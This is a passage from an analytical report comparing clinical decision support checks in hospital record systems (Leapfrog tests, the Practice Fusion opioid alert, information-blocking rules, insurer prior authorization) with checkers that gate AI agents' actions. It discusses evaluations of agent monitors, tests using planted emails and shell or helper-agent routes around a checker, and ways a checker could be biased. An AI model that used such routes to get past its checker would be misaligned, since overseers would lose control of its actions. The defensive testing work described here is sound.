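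The problem also occurs outside the Boston hospital, which had built its own record system. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine more cases from a range of organisations. The malfunctions involved the codes for how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or by injection, and caused both false and missing warnings.

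### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety ratings of US hospitals, has included a test of computerised physician order entry (CPOE) systems in its voluntary annual survey since 2008, according to its *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025).

A hospital downloads records for 10 to 14 fictitious patients, including their ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and adds them to its live record system. A clinician then enters a set of orders for these patients, some of them dangerous, and records every warning or block. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system correctly flags, excluding those for drugs the hospital cannot order.

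Each hospital gets a slightly different test, drawn at random from a larger pool, and staff have six hours to finish it. The test includes harmless orders, so a hospital cannot pass by warning about everything. Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that run out of time or report too many warnings on the harmless orders, but this happens to fewer than 1% of hospitals a year. Hospitals report their own results, so Leapfrog also audits them.

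*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, systems flagged 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The number of hospitals taking the test grew from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018, so part of the rise in scores may come from a change in which hospitals took it. Hospitals volunteer for the test, so the national average was probably lower.

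The choice of EHR vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Every major vendor had at least one hospital with a perfect score.

Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, provide the clearest evidence that accuracy differs from performance in place. They gave one version of the test to Medi-Span, a commercial product that checks drug orders, with every warning switched on. They then compared its score with the scores of hospitals that had installed it:

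| Type of dangerous order, 2018 | Medi-Span alone | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

Individual hospitals using the same product scored anywhere from 24.2% to 100%. Two of the five researchers work for the product's maker, which benefits if the hospitals' settings are blamed. The comparison is also a little unfair to hospitals, because a product that showed every possible warning would overwhelm clinicians. Hospitals had good reasons to switch some warnings off, but it is hard to see why so many would choose to miss potentially fatal orders.

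Co and colleagues report that scores have since risen to about 75%, but the figures are not strictly comparable because Leapfrog has changed the test's content and scoring. The current standard in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) requires hospitals to enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer and to flag at least 60% of common serious errors, so a hospital can meet it with a system that misses 40% of those errors.

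Public grades seem to encourage improvement. In 2017, hospitals that scored at least 50% received the public label "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", and those just below got "Substantial Demonstration". *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) compared hospitals on either side of the 50% cutoff. Those just below it improved by 8.4 percentage points more the following year, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to 17 points. The gain was clear only for simpler checks, such as allergies and drug interactions. Holmgren and Bates found no sign that hospitals did this by adding unnecessary warnings.

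### Conformance tests for agents

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, September 2026) presents a conformance profile, a list of requirements that a product must meet to claim compatibility. The profile, EBL-Core, covers the "execution boundary", the last point at which software can still refuse an action. It is meant to prevent cases such as a checker approving a transfer to Alice and the payee changing to Bob before the money moves.

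The checker receives one fully specified action, the user's stated intent, the policies and the required evidence. It allows or denies the action and records its reasoning in a form that other software can verify. An approval leads to a single-use grant for that exact action, much like the permits in Saha's protocol. The host must redeem the grant just before acting, and changing the payee or policy version invalidates it. A company's everyday policy can add restrictions to its root policy but cannot remove any.

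| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Allows or denies with a stable reason, and denies if the evaluation fails |
| 1 | Ties the decision to one exact action and to the policy versions |
| 2 | Issues single-use grants and checks conditions again at redemption |
| 3 | Has an independent verifier, a published test set and tests across implementations |

A product must reach level 2 to claim full conformance. Wu and colleagues tested a small reference program for financial transfers, which gave the expected result in all 34 decision tests and all 15 tests of what happens to an approval afterwards. In each of 100 further trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded.

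Writing the tests also exposed an ambiguity. The decision program and the verifier classified a transfer with no payee differently, one as malformed and the other as contrary to the user's intent. Two companies could easily have built products that were incompatible on this point. But the same team wrote both programs, which share some code, so agreement between independent products remains untested.

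Wu and colleagues state that conformance does not show that the evidence is true or that every payment goes through the check. If a database wrongly listed every supplier as approved, a conforming checker would approve payments to all of them. Microsoft's comparison of Python and Node programs has the same limit, because both programs can return the same wrong verdict.

### How accurately do agents' checkers judge?

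*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests a checker that compares each tool call with 170 rules and allows it, warns, blocks it or requests a review. The main test has 300 scenarios, 50 in each of six categories such as file operations and data leaks. Many come in similar pairs. For example, deleting a project's folder of downloaded packages is safe, but running the same command on the whole disk is not.

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions let through |
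|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails, with DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| AgentTrust's rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

The rules got the most verdicts right, but let through 7 of the 129 dangerous actions. Adding DeepSeek-V3, a language model, cut this to one but raised the number of safe actions flagged from 3 to 12 out of 133. A company whose agents can delete customer data might reasonably prefer the combination, despite its lower overall accuracy. But the combination takes about a second and a half per action, compared with under two milliseconds for the rules alone. DeepSeek-V3 was released in December 2024, and a newer model might well do better. NeMo Guardrails was designed for chatbots, so its poor result matters less.

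These figures probably overstate how well AgentTrust works, because Yang labelled the scenarios and also used them to guide development. An early version with 22 rules got 44.3% of the verdicts right, and 64 more rules raised that to 97.7%. Some of this gain is real progress, and some comes from fitting the rules to the test scenarios. Four optional rules recognise made-up addresses in the scenarios, such as "evil.com". Yang excludes these rules from the headline figure, which would rise to 97.0% if they were included.

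Yang calls a second, more varied set of 630 scenarios independent, but it comes from the same project. When a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and still included the scenario in the score. The reported accuracy is 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in another. Yang acknowledges that this is not a test on unseen cases. The score before Yang added the rules would better measure how AgentTrust handles unfamiliar actions.

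The tests also provide little evidence about how well a checker detects harmful sequences of actions, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. AgentTrust has a component that looks for these sequences, but switching it off changed neither score because every scenario is a single action.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a checker that compares an agent's whole sequence of tool calls with written rules for those tools. In one run, each call looked normal, but the agent estimated a car camera's motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects without validating it first. Across 152 labelled runs, the checker detected 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published tool bundles, including one caused by a defect that NVIDIA acknowledged. But the checker relies on receiving a complete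 record of the agent's tool calls, which an installation may not provide.

### Showing a supervisor the action before it runs

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether AI supervisors can prevent an agent's honest mistakes. They recorded small models working in a simulated back office for an online shop, and selected 62 runs that reliably failed and 25 that reliably succeeded. The supervisor follows a run without being told how it ends. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task is finished, it can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another.

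To score an intervention, the researchers restore the simulation to that moment, make the replacement and let the agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, because an agent sometimes recovers by itself:

Effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

For example, one agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. With a corrected email, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the original, an effect of 80 percentage points. That example comes from a companion test in which models diagnosed failed runs afterwards. The live supervisors did less well on average:

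| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

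The net score averages over all 87 runs and subtracts 5 points for each intervention. The top two are too close to separate.

An intervention often failed to save the task, but every supervisor would have looked nearly perfect if the researchers had counted only interventions. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The model achieved an effect of 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failed runs later, so skill at explaining incidents is a poor guide to skill at preventing them.

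Most runs were heading for failure, which is unlikely in normal use. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than four in ten of its interventions would be on failing runs. False alarms did little damage in this simulation because the agent usually completed the task anyway. The test also had no attackers, and replacing an action is harder than refusing it, so the results do not apply directly to a checker that only allows or denies actions.

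### What a Leapfrog-style test for agents would need

The test should run on the customer's own installation, with its real tools, policies and settings. It also has to be harmless, because a payment that the checker failed to block would otherwise go through. One approach is to replace the system each tool calls with a dummy that records the call and does nothing else, so that the runtime and the checker handle an ordinary-looking call. Obviously fake payees would be less suitable, since a checker could learn to recognise them, as AgentTrust's optional rules do.

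Testers should insert most of the dangerous calls directly into the runtime. A model asked to make them might refuse, as it sometimes did in Uchibeke's test, and the calls would then never reach the checker. Some cases should still start with a planted email, to test whether the host reports where an instruction came from. Others should attempt the same action through a shell or a helper agent, to look for routes around the checker. Afterwards, testers would have to restore the checker's history so that the test calls do not count against later work.

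The test cases have to be secret and change often. Canale and Soulis generate new tasks automatically, which would help, although their generator is public and a developer could study its patterns. Secrecy also makes faults harder to fix. Leapfrog, for example, tells hospitals their score in each category but not which orders they missed, except for potentially fatal ones.

A short test can't establish that a checker is very reliable. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n dangerous cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. A checker that misses 5.8% of dangerous actions would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 50 cases. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, it would have to catch every one of about 300 cases. The test also needs many harmless actions and a published false-alarm rate, or vendors could raise their scores by blocking more actions.

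A yearly test would also leave long gaps. Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that hospitals retest existing rules after every related change and monitor them continuously. An agent's host could send a known bad call to a dummy tool every hour and alert someone if the checker allowed it. This would quickly expose a check that a mistyped script path had disabled. A similar test would not have caught the amiodarone fault unless the test patient's record used the new drug code, so the test calls have to change along with the tools.

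Results should be public for each installation, since most of the variation between hospitals is lost in a vendor's average, and the same might be true for agents. Publication is riskier for agents because people deliberately attempt fraudulent payments, unlike drug interactions, and thieves could use a low score to choose which company to target. A company could publish its overall score after fixing the worst gaps, and show the details only to customers and auditors.

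## Who gains and who loses when outside checkers can plug in?

Makers of independent checkers gain the most, because they can sell to a host's customers without building a rival host. Hospitals gain a choice of checkers but have to vet each one. EHR vendors, which control the connection, have the most to lose because they may sell a competing checker. Patients can lose if someone with a commercial interest pays for the advice, as a drug company did in the Practice Fusion case.

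### What each party wants

| Party | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| EHR vendor | Customers get features it did not have to build | Sales of its own checker, and staff time spent on other companies' faults |
| Hospital | It can replace a checker without replacing its EHR | More suppliers to vet and monitor |
| Clinician | Better advice | Time spent on more warnings |
| Independent checker maker | Access to many hospitals | Dependence on each vendor's terms |
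| Insurer | It can show its payment rules before treatment | The cost of running a fast service |

An EHR vendor can put an outside checker at a disadvantage without refusing it. Suppose a vendor sells its own drug interaction checker, and a hospital wants to use the warfarin service instead. The vendor could call the service only when the clinician selects a drug, leave out the INR, or put the cards behind a tab that few people open. CDS Hooks permits all of this, and each choice could have an innocent explanation. The service's maker might not notice, because the EHR sends no feedback about cards that clinicians never saw.

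A missing hook is weak evidence that a vendor wants to exclude rivals. athenahealth's guide doesn't explain why the company supports only order-select, and Varghese had an ordinary engineering reason for not wanting to build the medication-prescribe hook at Epic.

Vendors have other good reasons for caution. Every extra service can delay the signature, and a faulty one could write an order into the wrong patient's record. ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, discussed some of these worries in December 2025 when it proposed the HTI-5 rule. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) mentions the danger of corrupt or misidentified patient data, as well as vendors' complaints about requesters who insist on unusual connections that take substantial money and staff to build.

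### The ban on information blocking

US law limits how far a vendor can act on these incentives. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans information blocking, which broadly means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. ONC's regulations list exceptions, including some for privacy and security. The test is more lenient for hospitals and doctors. McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* explains that a health care provider breaks the rule only if it knows the practice is unreasonable.

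Vendors and officials have argued about the ban from the start. In January 2020 Epic asked the government to delay the first rules because it thought they endangered patients' privacy. *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* (Inserro, 2020) reports that the health secretary, Alex Azar, dismissed such objections as "scare tactics" from defenders of the status quo. Epic was the country's largest EHR vendor, so delay also suited its business, but the privacy concern was real. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists a later court case brought by Epic in which GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing.

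The ban covers some of what a checker needs. The warfarin service accesses health information when it reads the medication list and modifies that information when it replaces an order. But it also needs the EHR to call it at the right moment and display its card. The law's definition is about information rather than timing or screen space, so a vendor could probably share all the data and still make the checker useless.

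ASTP/ONC proposed to narrow several of the exceptions:

| Existing rule | Proposal in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| A vendor may treat a third party's request to modify records as infeasible | Remove this ground for refusal |
| A vendor may refuse the requested method if the two sides cannot agree and it has offered at least two alternatives | Require all three listed alternatives, or remove this ground |
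| That ground is not available if a "substantial number" of similar requesters already have the same access | Make it unavailable if anybody has analogous access |
| The parties may negotiate fees freely for the method requested | Limit prices and terms, or apply the ordinary fee rules |
| The definitions of access and use do not mention automation | Name automation explicitly, including autonomous AI |

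The first ground already has a limit. A vendor generally cannot use it when the request comes from a hospital whose data the vendor handles, so a checker's maker is better off getting the hospital to make the request. ASTP/ONC worried that some vendors exploited confusion about this limit to keep other companies out of hospitals' record systems.

The change from "substantial number" to "anybody" would matter most to independent checkers. Suppose a vendor lets one favoured partner write orders into the EHR, and a rival of that partner asks for the same access. Under the existing rule, the vendor can offer alternatives and argue that one partner is not a substantial number. Under the proposal, it would have to give the rival similar access unless another exception applied, such as a specific security threat or an undue burden.

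healthapiguy, in *HTI-5*, warns that exclusive partnerships with EHR vendors would be at risk, and also describes the complaints about contracts. Some vendors were said to charge more than a fair market price, demand a share of the other company's revenue or claim rights to its inventions. The writer's firm sells advice on these rules to both sides. ASTP/ONC's own evidence consisted of public comments, queries and market observations, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

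None of these changes became law in October 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of HTI-5, trims the certification programme and leaves the information-blocking regulations unchanged. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC has delayed decisions on the proposed changes to those regulations rather than abandoned them. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), had objected to the proposals and welcomed the delay.

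AI agents may have some protection anyway. In a December 2025 answer reproduced in ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026), ONC explained that interfering with access by agentic AI could violate existing regulations. A vendor that lets a nurse look up laboratory results would therefore need a reason to refuse her agent the same access, beyond the fact that the agent is software.

An EHR vendor might require every outside agent to pass its actions through the vendor's own checker. That could be a sensible precaution, a way to slow down competitors, or both. ASTP/ONC's reading of the security exception offers a useful test, under which the vendor is expected to identify a specific threat, not just a general fear of agents.

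The ban's practical effect is uncertain. Olsen (2026) reported in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* that in July 2026 fewer of the organisations that exchange records between providers said they had experienced information blocking, but ONC thought some companies might still be doing it often. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that investigations into information blocking are often lengthy and that penalties arrive long after the conduct. A small checker company could run out of money before it won its case.

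### The alert that a drug company paid for

An open interface does not guarantee honest advice. Practice Fusion gave doctors its EHR for free and earned money partly by selling alerts to drug companies. In 2016 it sold an alert to an opioid manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as accurate, calls the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". Brouwer (2020), in a Vermont newspaper, identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

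The companies began talking in 2013, and one early idea was to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse. They dropped it in favour of an alert that would increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are more dangerous than the immediate-release kind and were more profitable for the manufacturer. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would add 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person.

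Practice Fusion received $959,700 under the contract, including $144,600 for a study of past records. The company had included a study partly to make the deal look like a medical project. The contract also included promises to follow national guidelines and not to promote the manufacturer's own products, so a hospital that had asked to see it might have been reassured.

The manufacturer's marketing staff then helped design the alert. In January 2016 one of them proposed a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid, hoping to make them reconsider the treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved a version that mentioned these drugs. In March the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they used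 opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. People working on the alert read the guideline but did not follow it.

The finished product prompted the doctor to record a pain score, then suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with repeated high scores or chronic pain. Finally, it prompted the doctor to choose a follow-up plan from a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and opioids. The menu listed extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid, and did not mark them as riskier than the other options.

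This bias would have been hard to notice from a single alert, because asking about pain is normal and opioids are an accepted treatment for some patients. A conformance test would not have caught it, because the format was not the problem. An accuracy test based on the CDC guideline could have caught it by checking whether the menu offered extended-release drugs to a patient who should not start with them.

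The alert fired about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. At the contract price, each alert cost less than half a cent. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release drugs. The presentation also showed that these drugs were the least effective of the treatments compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. A lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

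Doctors who received the alerts prescribed more extended-release opioids than doctors who did not. That does not show how many prescriptions the alerts caused, since doctors who treat more pain may also have received more alerts. The agreement with prosecutors, published by the Department of Justice (2020), contains a statement that the alerts caused "tens of thousands" of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion promised to admit this only if it broke the agreement and did not correct the breach.

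Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the civil settlement covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had disabled a certified function for exporting patient records, so doctors had to contact the company to get their data out. If so, the company made it harder for doctors to leave while selling drug companies access to the doctors' screens. Practice Fusion did not admit these civil allegations.

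The agreement required an outside organisation to approve every sponsored alert before release. Federal prosecutors chose this overseer for a three-year term, according to a filing by Practice Fusion's parent company, Veradigm (2020). The overseer resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had given it too little access to information and witnesses, left some of its expenses unpaid, and not replaced it. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

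### When an agent's vendor owns the checker

An agent vendor can own the model that proposes an action, the runtime that carries it out and the checker that judges it. This arrangement has advantages, because the vendor's checker can have access to the user's original request and the whole session, and the vendor can fix all three parts together. It becomes a problem if customers cannot add an outside checker.

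Whether a vendor opens its interface depends partly on its size. Suppose a vendor earns $400,000 a year from its own checker and expects to lose half of that if outside checkers can connect. Supporting the connections would cost another $300,000, so opening the interface would cost $500,000. If each new customer is worth $10,000 a year, the vendor needs 50 customers who would not have bought the agent otherwise. A small vendor might win them from rivals, but one that already serves most of the market has fewer left to win. The larger vendor would have more reason to stay closed, unless its existing customers threatened to leave.

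So far, agent vendors have been fairly open. Anthropic lets Claude Code customers install their own hooks even though it also supplies a checker, and Microsoft designed the Agent Control Specification to work with other companies' frameworks. But customers would still have to rewrite their hooks to switch products.

Vendors may become less open as the market matures. They are now competing for customers that want control over their agents. Once a customer has written hundreds of policies for one product, the vendor is less likely to lose that customer by disappointing it.

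Owning the checker also lets the vendor decide which mistakes it makes. Anthropic, for example, chose to add a second look to its fast filter, which greatly reduced false alarms but let more dangerous calls through. If 0.1% of calls are dangerous, the error rates Anthropic measured would give roughly these results for 10,000 calls:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 849 | 40 |
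| Dangerous calls missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second look avoids about 809 false alarms and lets through about one additional dangerous call. If a false alarm costs a dollar, the second look is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous call costs less than about $780. It may suit a programmer whose files are backed up. A bank, where one bad transfer could cost $50,000, should prefer the stricter filter.

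A vendor has some reason to make its checker too lenient, because users complain about false alarms and may switch to another product, while the customer usually bears most of the damage when the checker misses a harmful action. A company that sells only checkers is tempted to make them too strict, because a long list of blocked actions looks like good value.

Someone could also pay to bias an agent's checker. Suppose a payment company sponsors a free checker that holds transfers made through rival services for human review but approves the sponsor's immediately. Each review would look prudent, much as each option on Practice Fusion's menu looked medically normal. The agent's owner would gradually use the sponsor more because it caused fewer delays. Doctors could ignore Practice Fusion's menu, but an agent's runtime applies the checker's verdict automatically. If the checker used a shared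 interface, the same bias could spread to many vendors' agents at once.

### Rules that would address these conflicts

| Conflict | Possible rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's vendor favours its own checker | Give the customer's chosen checker the same hooks, data and time limit | The vendor may hold back new features to avoid sharing them |
| The host ignores or hides verdicts | Record what happened to every verdict and give the customer the log | The vendor writes the log |
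| The vendor overcharges rivals | Publish the fees, and base them on the cost of the connection | Costs are hard to audit |
| A seller pays for favourable verdicts | Ban funding from anyone who profits from the recommended action | Payments can be disguised |
| The overseer depends on the company it oversees | Let customers or a regulator appoint it, and collect its fees in advance | Somebody still has to enforce its access |

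The equal-access rule should cover when a checker is called and how its answer is used, as well as what data it receives. Otherwise, a vendor could comply with the rule and still call an outside checker too late or ignore its answer. An outside "deny" should stop an agent's action just as the vendor's own "deny" does. But an outside "allow" should not override the vendor's safeguards, because a careless customer could then disable them by installing a bad checker.

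A strict version of this rule may lead vendors to avoid experimental connections altogether, because they would have to offer everyone whatever they offer one partner. A time-limited exemption for pilots, perhaps a year, would help, provided that the vendor announces the pilot publicly. Otherwise a favoured partner could remain in a "pilot" indefinitely.

Disclosure should cover who paid for a checker, who wrote its rules and who asked for changes. CDS Hooks requires each card to name its source but has no standard field for a sponsor. Adding one would help hospitals compare services, though a doctor who spends five seconds on a card is unlikely to read the sponsor's name. Owners of agents could use the information more easily, for example by refusing to install any checker funded by a company that sells what their agents buy.

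Disclosure would probably not have stopped Practice Fusion, because its contract described the deal as a guideline-based project with a study attached. A funding ban would address the motive directly, but it would have to cover research grants and consulting fees as well as payments for the alert. It would also remove some useful free services. For instance, a drug company might sponsor a reminder about an underused vaccine. Independent approval of each sponsored rule is a reasonable compromise if the sponsor has no say in who approves it.

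Customers can also test a checker for bias themselves by sending it pairs of actions that differ only in the supplier's name, such as the same $600 payment through two services. If the checker repeatedly approves one and delays the other, its maker should have to explain why. The difference may be justified, for example if one service has a worse record of fraud.

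## What brought outside checks into use: choice, certification or mandate?

Certification combined with a financial incentive to use the check looks most promising, although the evidence for it is only months old. In the first five years of CDS Hooks, voluntary use led mainly to designs and pilots. A legal mandate to check orders for expensive scans failed. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent almost ten years preparing to enforce the mandate and never refused a claim under it.

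### Voluntary use of CDS Hooks

*New Standards for Clinical Decision Support* (Taber et al., 2021) reviewed the medical literature on projects built on the newer standards and found 44 articles as of October 2020. SMART, the companion standard for apps that run inside an EHR, appeared in 22 of them, and CDS Hooks in eight. Only five of the 44 described a system in everyday use, while 24 described one still at the design stage.

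Articles are a poor measure of use, since a hospital that buys a commercial checker has little reason to write about it. But later evidence also suggests limited use. In 2024 the gonorrhea project still found only partial support in a few EHR products, and HL7's level 5 rating for the order-sign hook guarantees production use in only two EHR products.

A 2020 federal rule required certified EHRs to support SMART by the end of 2022, whereas CDS Hooks had no certification criterion until 2025. Regulation cannot fully explain SMART's lead, because SMART was already well ahead in 2020. SMART is also less demanding for EHR vendors to support. An app opens when a clinician wants it, but a hook runs whenever she signs an order, so the vendor has to worry about delays and what appears on her screen.

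Clinicians forget to open apps. *Using CDS Hooks to increase SMART on FHIR app utilization* (Morgan et al., 2022) tested whether a CDS Hooks prompt would help, using a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups rather than individuals to each arm. The prompts increased use of the app. Greater use does not necessarily mean better care, but the result gives app makers and hospitals a reason to want the standard. EHR vendors, who have to build the hook, gain less from it.

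### The mandate to check scans

In April 2014 Congress passed a law requiring clinicians to consult approved software before ordering a CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare outpatient. If a clinician wanted an MRI for a patient with back pain, the software would compare her order with published criteria and report that the scan met them, did not meet them, or was not covered by them. She could order the scan whatever the result. The radiology provider would then put the result on its claim, and Medicare would refuse to pay a claim without it.

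Congress acted on thin evidence. Medicare had already tried such software in a demonstration project, and Hussey and colleagues published an analysis in *JAMA* in 2015, the year after the law passed. The software could not match about two-thirds of the orders to any criterion. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from 73.7% to 81.0% once clinicians began to see the advice. A later randomised trial by Doyle and colleagues (2019) found that similar advice cut the scans it targeted by about 6%, with no clear change in the total number of expensive scans. The check probably did some good, but it could not assess many of the orders.

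The programme's history is mostly one of postponement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Congress passes the law |
| January 2017 | Original start date, which Medicare misses |
| January 2020 | A test period begins, with no penalties |
| 2022 | Medicare announces that penalties will not start in January 2023 |
| November 2023 | The fee rule for 2024 pauses the programme and withdraws its regulations |

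Few providers took part in the test period. Medicare estimated that 9% to 10% of the relevant claims in 2020 included enough information to comply, and that another 6% to 7% included some of it. Providers faced no penalty for leaving it out, and the pandemic had begun, so these figures are weak evidence of what they would have done under pressure to comply.

Problems with claims processing finally stopped the programme. The law exempted emergencies and applied only in certain settings, and Medicare's payment system could not reliably identify which claims were subject to the requirement. Under strict enforcement, Medicare would have refused some valid claims, and it was concerned that patients might be billed instead. It could not switch to another form of proof, such as an occasional audit, because the law required reporting on claims. The law is still in force, but no regulations implement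 it.

The penalty was also aimed at the wrong party. If the clinician skipped the check, the radiology provider lost the payment. To protect itself, the provider would have needed proof of the check from every practice that sent it patients, and that proof had to pass from the clinician's software to the order and then to the bill. An agent's host would face the same difficulty if a bank refused payments that lacked proof of a check that another company was supposed to have run.

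### How an insurer's checker works

Prior authorization is an insurer's agreement, before a treatment is given, to cover it, and the insurer can refuse to pay without it. Insurers require prior authorization for only some treatments, and their rules differ and change often. Coverage Requirements Discovery (CRD), the insurers' guide described earlier, automates checking whether a treatment needs it.

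Suppose a clinician orders an MRI of a patient's knee. The EHR first has to identify the patient's insurer and locate that insurer's service. It may call the service as soon as the clinician selects the scan, using the order-select hook. The insurer doesn't have to answer at that point, and the EHR can ignore any answer it gets. The call is still useful because the insurer can start looking up the patient's plan before the clinician finishes the order.

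When she signs, the EHR calls again through order-sign. This time the insurer has to return a system action that adds coverage information to the order. In shortened form, with made-up values, it might contain this:

```json
{ "extension": [
  { "url": "covered", "valueCode": "covered" },
  { "url": "pa-needed", "valueCode": "auth-needed" },
  { "url": "doc-needed", "valueCode": "clinical" },
  { "url": "coverage-assertion-id", "valueString": "KN-20931" }
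]}
```

The plan covers the scan, but the insurer has to approve it first and wants clinical documents. The last line identifies this answer, so the hospital can refer to it in a dispute. The staff who handle authorizations can see all this in the order and start work.

CRD also deals with the ambiguity of empty replies in CDS Hooks. In CRD version 2.2.1, HL7 requires insurers to return coverage information in response to the three main hooks, even if they can only say that they need more details. The exceptions are errors and cases where the order already has the information and nothing has changed. HL7 also forbids insurers from requiring data outside the guide's agreed definitions for a valid answer, so an insurer can't insist on a private field that only one EHR supplies.

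Sometimes nobody has chosen the imaging centre when the clinician signs the order. A third hook, order-dispatch, fires when somebody chooses one, perhaps days later. The insurer can then report that the centre is outside its network and suggest another. The remaining main hook, appointment-book, allows the same check when staff schedule a visit.

If the EHR cannot find the patient's coverage, or finds two policies and does not identify the right one, the insurer's service has to return an error. The EHR may tell the clinician that the service is unavailable, and she carries on. The same applies if the answer takes longer than the five- or ten-second limit described earlier. A missing answer leads to a phone call by staff or a refused claim, so failing open is reasonable here.

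CRD covers only how to find out what the insurer requires. Two companion guides cover the remaining steps. One describes how to fetch the insurer's questionnaire and help staff fill it in from the patient's record, and the other describes how to submit the request and retrieve the decision.

### Pressure on insurers, vendors and hospitals

A 2024 Medicare rule requires most Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and marketplace insurers to offer a software connection for prior authorization by 1 January 2027. It excludes employers' plans. It also excludes drugs, so it would not apply to the antibiotic for the warfarin patient. The rule specifies what the connection must do. It recommended CRD and the companion guides but did not require them.

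The certification rule for EHRs, HTI-4, is more specific about the protocol. ASTP/ONC added these criteria in 2025:

| Criterion | What a certified EHR can do |
|---|---|
| Coverage Requirements Discovery | Ask an insurer what it requires |
| Documentation Templates and Rules | Assemble the documents for a request |
| Prior Authorization Support | Submit the request and check its status |
| Workflow triggers | Call an outside service through CDS Hooks |
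| Subscriptions | Receive a notice when something changes |

A vendor that certifies to the first criterion must also certify to the fourth. CDS Hooks therefore entered the certification programme largely as part of insurance paperwork, after ten years in which its clinical uses had not led to its inclusion. A vendor that builds the connection for insurers has also done much of the work needed to connect a drug interaction service, although CRD doesn't require it to connect one.

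Vendors don't have to seek these certificates, but they face pressure from customers, because hospitals and clinicians in Medicare's reporting programmes must report on electronic prior authorization from 2027. Under Medicare's 2024 definition of the measure, they needed to make only one electronic request during the reporting period, unless an exclusion applied. That requirement is very low, but a hospital can't meet it with an EHR that has no connection.

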